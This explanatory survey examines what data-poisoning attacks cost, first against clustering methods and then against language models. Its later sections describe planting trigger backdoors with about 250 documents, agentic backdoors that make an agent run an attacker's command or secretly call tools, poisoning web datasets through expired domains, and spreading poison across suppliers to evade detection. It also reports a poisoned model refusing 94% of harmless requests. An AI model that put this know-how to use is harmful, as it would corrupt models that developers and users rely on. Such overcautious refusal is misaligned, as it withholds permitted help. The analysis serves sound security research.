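| Minimise the cost of the current step | 3,372 |
| Plan 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Know all future data | 1,256 |

Doing nothing leads to a high cost because the centres move away from the attacker's targets. The attacker who considers only the current step does little better, since a large change has a high immediate cost and moves the centres only slightly. The planner makes large changes early to move the centres quickly towards their targets, then needs only small changes to keep them there. It does almost as well as an attacker who knows the future.

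This is the opposite of the Boiling Frog attack on network traffic, which begins with small changes and increases them. Gradual growth makes sense against a defender who compares each week with the last, while moving quickly makes sense for an attacker who is penalized at each step for being far from the target, with later penalties counting less. A model without a defender can't show whether the large early changes would end the attack before it achieved anything.

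The totals are also hard to interpret as a measure of visibility, because they combine the size of the changes with the attacker's distance from the goal. Two attacks with the same total of 1,265 could look very different to a defender, so an analyst concerned with detection would need the two terms separately.

On five real datasets with soft k-means, the attacker who planned ahead again did nearly as well as the one who knew all future data, while the attacker who considered only the current step did hardly any better than not attacking.

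### The cost of computing an attack

Most clustering methods have no smooth formula that an attacker can use to work out which way to move a point, so the attacker has to propose a change, run the clustering algorithm, check the result and try again. Cinà and colleagues ran the algorithm 110 times for each attack in their main experiments. They treat this number as a budget because a real service may limit how many queries it accepts.

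Computing time matters even more to someone assessing robustness. An attacker can stop after finding one attack that works, but an evaluator wants to know how the damage changes with the number of altered points and the size of the changes. On three datasets, Villani and colleagues tried 20 values for the share of points altered and 12 limits on the size of the changes, or 240 combinations. At 110 steps per combination, testing one dataset takes 26,400 runs of the clustering algorithm, which would take about three days if each run took ten seconds.

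*Sonic* saves time by processing the clean points once, saving the result and adding only the altered points at each step. This works because most of the data stay the same throughout the attack, so the distances between clean points don't change. It uses FISHDBC, a fast approximation of HDBSCAN*, a successor to DBSCAN that adapts to clusters of different densities. The final altered points then go to the real target algorithm.

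| Data | Share of points altered | Speed compared with rerunning the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 27 times faster |
| Handwritten digits | 10% | 8 to 10 times faster |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 1% | 84 times faster |
| Photos (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 22 times faster |

*Sonic* did similar damage to the slower method. Its computing time grows with the number of points the attacker alters, while the slower method takes the same time however many are altered. Despite this difference, the two attacks would look much the same to a defender.

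Slow attacks can make a system look safer than it is, because the evaluator may run out of time before trying the most damaging combination. In a small example of this, attacking HDBSCAN* directly on the photos took so long that Villani and colleagues tested only 81 combinations and altered at most 10% of the points, instead of 20%.

They also tested the altered points on other clustering methods. Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members, and average linkage uses the average distance between their members. The attacker could alter either 1% of the points by at most 0.2 per feature, or 10% by at most 0.5. The scores below measure how similar the clusterings are before and after the attack, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance.

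| Target method | 1% altered, by at most 0.2 | 10% altered, by at most 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HDBSCAN* | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Biggio and colleagues had expected methods based on averages or density to be more robust to poisoning than single linkage. In this test, the methods based on averages were far more robust, but HDBSCAN*, which is based on density, was not. HDBSCAN* scored low partly because the scoring treats every point left out of the clusters as a separate cluster.

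The last three methods were robust, and not merely because the attacker had prepared for a different one. When the attacker aimed the smaller attack directly at Ward's method, the score still fell only to 0.98. An attack with the same 1% of points could therefore ruin one clustering and barely affect another, and no cost based only on the attacker's changes would reflect that difference.

### What a defender could actually observe

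In three of the five cost models in the table, the main limit or cost depends on the distance between a point's original and altered versions.

| What the attacker pays for or must limit | Assumed form of detection | Clustering methods tested | What the cost leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farthest move of any sample | None modelled | Single linkage | Number of samples moved |
| Outlier score of one altered point | Outlier filter | k-means, Ward | Impossible values and odd combinations of features |
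| Number of changed features × largest change | A person looking at the data | k-means, Ward, spectral clustering | Number of points altered, and whether they become outliers |
| Squared size of each change, summed over time | None modelled | Soft k-means | Number of points altered |
| Number of changed features, with limits on size and share of points | A person looking at the data | HDBSCAN*, DBSCAN* and linkage methods | Whether the altered points become outliers |

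Mohus and Li (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reviewed 86 papers, ten of them on clustering, and found that most attacks use a distance to limit how much they alter samples. Their percentages are less useful here because they combine distances that limit an attack with distances that measure its success. Mohus and Li also found few defences for unsupervised learning apart from differential privacy, which may be one reason these studies had no standard detector to test against.

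A defender often can't observe the distance that counts as the attacker's cost. If someone alters a malware sample before submitting it, the company sees only the altered version. It can tell whether that version looks unusual, but not how far it is from the original. In the bell-curve example, moving a value from 3.2 to 0 makes it look more ordinary, while the smaller move from 3.2 to 4.2 makes it look more suspicious.

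Distance from the original is a better measure of whether malware still works or a person would still recognise an image. It can also measure detection risk if the defender has an approximate copy of the original, such as an earlier reading from the same sensor, because a small change might then pass as normal variation.

Comparing a file with an exact copy reveals even the smallest change. Many systems store a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Suppose the company checks a random 1% of its stored files against their checksums. By the exposure formula, an attacker who has altered 100 files has a 63% chance of being caught, whether each change affects one byte or a thousand. The attacker should therefore alter as few files as possible, so the number of altered points is again the right cost for this defence.

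Of the five models, only the outlier constraint uses a quantity that a company could calculate without the original data, and its designers didn't run the filter they had in mind. Two studies did test defences against their own attacks (a clean-up program in Crussell and Kegelmeyer's, random shifts in Bhargava's), but both measured the attack by the number of inserted points. A direct test of the newer costs would run one detector on attacks that do equal damage but differ in the number of altered points, the size of the changes and the outlier score. The best cost for that detector would be the one that correlated most closely with how often it caught the attacks.

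## Does the number or the share of poisoned points matter in very large training sets?

When the attacker wants to plant a hidden behaviour that a rare phrase triggers, the number of poisoned documents has mattered much more than their share. In the largest test, 250 documents were enough to do this in language models trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. In other experiments, the number needed ranged from about 20 to more than 2,500, depending on the behaviour and on how the defender trained the model. The share matters more when the attacker wants to damage a model in general.

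### Why the two measures come apart

As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned points becomes a smaller share of it. A larger dataset makes an attack harder if the attack needs a fixed share of poisoned points, but gives no protection if it needs a fixed number.

The simple learners differ in whether the number or the share of poisoned points matters. Moving the crude detector's average by 1 takes 112 files among 1,000 clean ones and about 111,000 among a million, which is roughly the same share. Hiding an anomaly from DBSCAN takes the same number of points at either size if the gap and the settings don't change.

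Language models are the main test of which pattern holds at scale. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. The text is mostly unlabelled, and much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal, is to use 20 tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model).

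Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that would be 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could place.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

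They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training text. They trained every model size on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models.

The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 in every combination tested, while attacks with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model.

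The "near-constant" result is imprecise because the experiments tested only three numbers of poisoned documents. The true minimum lies somewhere between 101 and 250 at each model size, so it could have more than doubled between the smallest model and the largest without being detected. The Chinchilla-optimal amount of text grew almost 22-fold over that range. A minimum that grew in proportion to the data would have passed 2,100 documents, and one that grew with the square root of the data would have passed 460. The results rule out both and allow growth no faster than roughly the 0.3 power of the amount of data.

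During training, models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially when the training set contained 500.

The models trained on more text were also larger, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned points. The runs with half and double the text separate these two effects, but they vary the amount of text only fourfold.

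### Proportion, order and training settings

To vary the mixture with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its training. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

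The one exception was that poisoned samples were less effective when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of samples a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

The researchers also poisoned three saved copies of the model, taken about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and at the end. All three learned the backdoor after four batches made up entirely of poison, however much clean text they had already seen. Four batches are about 4,100 samples, many times the 250 documents of the main experiment, so the constant number can differ greatly depending on the behaviour being taught and how the poison is arranged. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

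The pattern held in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on a smaller set of example conversations. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

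The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results in which the number of poisoned points needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By that formula, growing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number by about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well.

The learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each update, mattered far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned points needed from 20 to 90. The defender controls this setting, though lowering it presumably slows legitimate learning too.

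The order of the examples also mattered more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor almost completely.

### Harder behaviours and later tests

Souly and colleagues didn't test models above 13 billion parameters or behaviours more complex than the ones they tested in smaller models. They also didn't establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the realistic training that turns a model into an assistant. In a small-scale imitation of safety training, they fine-tuned the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, which reduced the success of the German backdoor to near zero on Pythia and below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

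In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more difficult backdoor, which has to survive later training on clean data. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent run the attacker's command. The results below are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, at a poisoned share of 0.1%. The attack succeeds on a prompt if the agent issues the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

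| Trigger | Poison that states the rule in ordinary prose | Poison that imitates conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary kind of file path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| A rare string of characters | 10.5% | 0.0% |

All four attacks used the same share of the text, so whether the backdoor survived depended on the wording of the documents and the choice of trigger. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, the better design with the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger result with 250 documents in their main experiment. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share, but it does show that 250 documents is not a general threshold.

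*SilentCall* (2026) separates the effects of the number and share of poisoned examples in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The backdoor makes an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge, and a run counts as a success if this works at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and runs commonly succeeded from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples.

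The share still mattered for concealment. Clean examples teach the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor no longer stays hidden if the attacker inserts more poisoned examples than there are clean ones. The attacker therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples but must also keep their share below a maximum. The clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, from 795 examples to 3,181.

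*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides some supporting evidence, though it reports only shares. The researchers made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the share. The table compares two models after pretraining. The last column shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model favoured the attacker's company than a clean model did.

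| Parameters | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Within each pair, the share of poisoned tokens differs tenfold, but the number of poisoned tokens and the effects are nearly the same. This is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to separate number from share, because model size also differs within each pair and the poison consisted of many copies of 40 short texts.

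The two pretraining studies found opposite effects of model size on how well poisoning survives later training. Larger models kept the backdoor better in the tests by Hu and colleagues but lost more of the bias in those by Graf and colleagues. In the latter tests, with a poisoned share of 0.1%, later training reduced the shift in a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 19.0 points to 2.6. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning rarely changes how a model responds to an unusual trigger but does affect how it talks about companies in general.

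### General damage depends on the share

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, by Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), concerns an attacker who wants to make a model worse at predicting clean text. In their pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

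Training minimises an average loss in which the clean data have weight 1 − ε and the poison has weight ε. If this loss is smooth and the clean data firmly determine the model's parameters, a small amount of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Because the clean model sits at a minimum of the clean loss, a small move raises that loss in proportion to the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and attribute them to rare, extreme data that break these assumptions. But as long as the exponent a is positive, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage as clean text accumulates.

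A backdoor probably escapes this dilution because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't undo what the model learned from the poisoned points. Similarly, in DBSCAN, clean points far from the gap between two clusters don't break a chain of poisoned points across it. This explanation also fits the distinction between targeted and indiscriminate attacks, because an attacker who wants errors everywhere has to counteract all the clean data.

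### Clean data can help the attacker

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had produced under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists produced without the instruction, in response to requests with another name or no name, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael.

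The number of poisoned examples had not changed, but their share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples supply a contrast. If every example has both the task and the name, the model can't learn which of them goes with the hidden trait. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the trait goes with the name.

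The same thing happened with visible poison. After fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names, all for users called Michael, one model took on a 19th-century manner in at most 10% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 current bird names for other users raised this share to 77%. When only 100 of the examples were outdated names and the total stayed the same, the share was 8%, so the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

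The effect in these experiments depended on clean data that closely resembled the poison, and unrelated data weakened it. Testing suspicious data by training a model on those data alone can therefore miss a backdoor that training on the full dataset would produce.

### Share and trigger strength

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, by Seddik and Seddik (2026), describes the attack cost with two quantities, the poisoned share π and the trigger strength α. The share affects how easily a defender comes across the poison, and the strength affects how visible the trigger is. For each share, the paper's budget curve gives the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate.

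Their model has two classes of points, each a bell-shaped cloud. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, moves each of those points a distance α in the trigger's direction, which is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and gives them the other class's label. The attack modifies existing points rather than inserting new ones. Because π is a fraction of one class, the poisoned share of all the data is π/2.

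A linear classifier learns to respond to the trigger's direction with a weight proportional to πα. A new point with the trigger lies a distance α in that direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². To keep the success rate constant as π falls, the attacker has to keep πα² constant, which gives

α ∝ π^(−1/2).

The second learner is a single artificial neuron that can also respond to the square of a feature, a direction in the data that it has adapted to the poison. This is a simple form of feature learning. Training gives the squared feature a weight proportional to πα², and on a triggered point the square itself is proportional to α². The effect is proportional to πα⁴, so

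α ∝ π^(−1/4).

| Reduction in share | Stronger trigger without feature learning | Stronger trigger with feature learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100-fold | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 10,000-fold | 100 times | 10 times |

In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean data is at most proportional to π², so a defender who checks only accuracy is unlikely to notice a small attack.

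Seddik and Seddik suggest that this mechanism may explain the constant number that Souly and colleagues found, but it explains only part of that result. If the number of poisoned points is fixed and the dataset grows, their share π falls as 1/n, so the trigger's strength has to grow as n^(1/4). Going from 12 billion tokens to 260 billion would require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, yet Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. With a fixed trigger, the one-neuron model predicts that the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data.

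The experiments were also far from those conditions. Seddik and Seddik fitted the two exponents at values of π between 1% and 36%, using simulated data and data modelled on three sets of images. The smallest of these shares is thousands of times the one in the 13-billion-parameter model. They found that an ordinary network needed a weaker trigger when it learned features than when its features stayed fixed. This supports the direction of the effect in larger networks, but not the exponent. It is also unclear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase in a text.

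### Random checks of a large corpus

In the exposure argument, the chance that a defender notices any given point is fixed. This assumption is reasonable if the defender's effort grows with the data, but a team of reviewers can read only a limited number of documents. Suppose they read 10,000 documents chosen at random from a corpus that contains 250 poisoned ones, and recognise every poisoned document they read.

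| Documents in the corpus | Expected poisoned documents read | Chance of finding at least one | Reading needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 92% | 11,900 |
| 10 million | 0.25 | 22% | 119,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0025 | 0.25% | 11.9 million |

If an attack works with a fixed number of poisoned documents, reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 documents are less likely to find one as the corpus grows. A larger corpus would not help hide an attack that needed a 0.1% share, because the reviewers would expect to read 10 poisoned documents at any corpus size.

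The attacker also has less reason to limit the number of poisoned documents in a large corpus. Among a billion documents, inserting 2,500 instead of 250 raises the chance of discovery from 0.25% to about 2.5%. That added risk is small enough to be worth taking if the extra documents make the attack more reliable.

An automatic filter can scan every document, so its chance of catching a given one doesn't fall as the corpus grows, but the number of false alarms rises. If a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, one in every 41 flagged documents would be poisoned in a corpus of 10 million, but only one in about 4,000 in a corpus of a billion. A defender can avoid reviewing them by hand by deleting everything the filter flags, since losing 0.1% of the text does little harm.

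The filter does not have to be perfect to stop the smallest attack. Removing 60% of the 250 documents leaves 100, which were too few to work in Souly and colleagues' tests. But an attacker who expects this filter could insert 625 documents so that 250 remain.

### Inserted points and trained-on points

Developers don't train on everything they collect, so the number that an attacker inserts can differ greatly from the number that reaches the model. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for poison posted in public comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

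0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into training. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, which the attacker can see in advance. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, and all of them accepted the post, the number would be about 6,300. The analyst therefore has to say whether the attack cost counts attempts, successful posts or documents in the final dataset.

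The number of poisoned points may also not be comparable across studies, because the points differ in length and content. Graf and colleagues' poisoned comments averaged about 38 words on an otherwise normal page, while the documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect as 250 of those documents.

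Selection can also work in the attacker's favour. Before fine-tuning, developers often score a pool of examples for usefulness and keep only the best. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, by Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), studies a supplier who tailors harmful examples to score well. If r is the poisoned share of the pool, and S_p and S_c are the fractions of poisoned and clean examples that the developer keeps, the poisoned share changes by a factor of

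E = S_p / [r S_p + (1 − r) S_c].

In a test with false facts, poison made up 1% of the pool. The developer kept the top 5% for training, and poison's share of that data was 10.78 times as high, at almost 11%.

In a pool of 100,000 examples, the attacker would insert 1,000 and the developer would keep 5,000, of which 539 would be poisoned. Selection would raise the poisoned share more than tenfold but cut the number of poisoned examples by almost half. It would therefore make the attack much stronger if the share is what matters, but weaker if the number is. Ren and colleagues' training runs don't settle which matters, because they compare selected sets of equal size, in which number and share rise together.

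Selecting training data by score can raise or lower the share of poisoned points, depending on the scoring method and the kind of harm. When 9% to 10% of the pool was poisoned and the top-scoring 15% was kept, one method multiplied the share of insecure code by 6.67 but slightly reduced the share of examples that teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Another method removed all the insecure code but multiplied the share of refusal examples by 6.07, and the resulting model refused 94% of harmless requests.

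Ren and colleagues propose keeping only examples that two dissimilar scoring methods both rank highly. This filter removed all the insecure code and cut the factor for false facts from 3.59 to 0.67. They also test for suppliers whose examples are selected more often than chance would explain. The stricter version of that test had a detection rate of only 17% to 29% when the attacker divided the poison among six suppliers. Spreading the same number of points over more suppliers can therefore lower the risk of detection.

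### What poisoning costs in money

The best-known estimate of what data poisoning costs comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023). *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites it for an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60. The dataset lists the images' web addresses instead of storing the images, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can change what later users download from it. This attack modifies existing points rather than inserting new ones.

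In a dataset of about 400 million images, a share of 0.01% is about 40,000 images, and poisoning them for $60 works out to 0.15 cents each. At that price, poisoning the same share of a dataset ten times as large would cost $600, while the cost of poisoning a fixed number of images would not change. For example, 250 images would cost less than 40 cents in either dataset. However, an attacker has to buy whole domains rather than individual images, and a domain may supply one image or thousands. The total cost therefore depends more on the number of domains than on the number of poisoned images.
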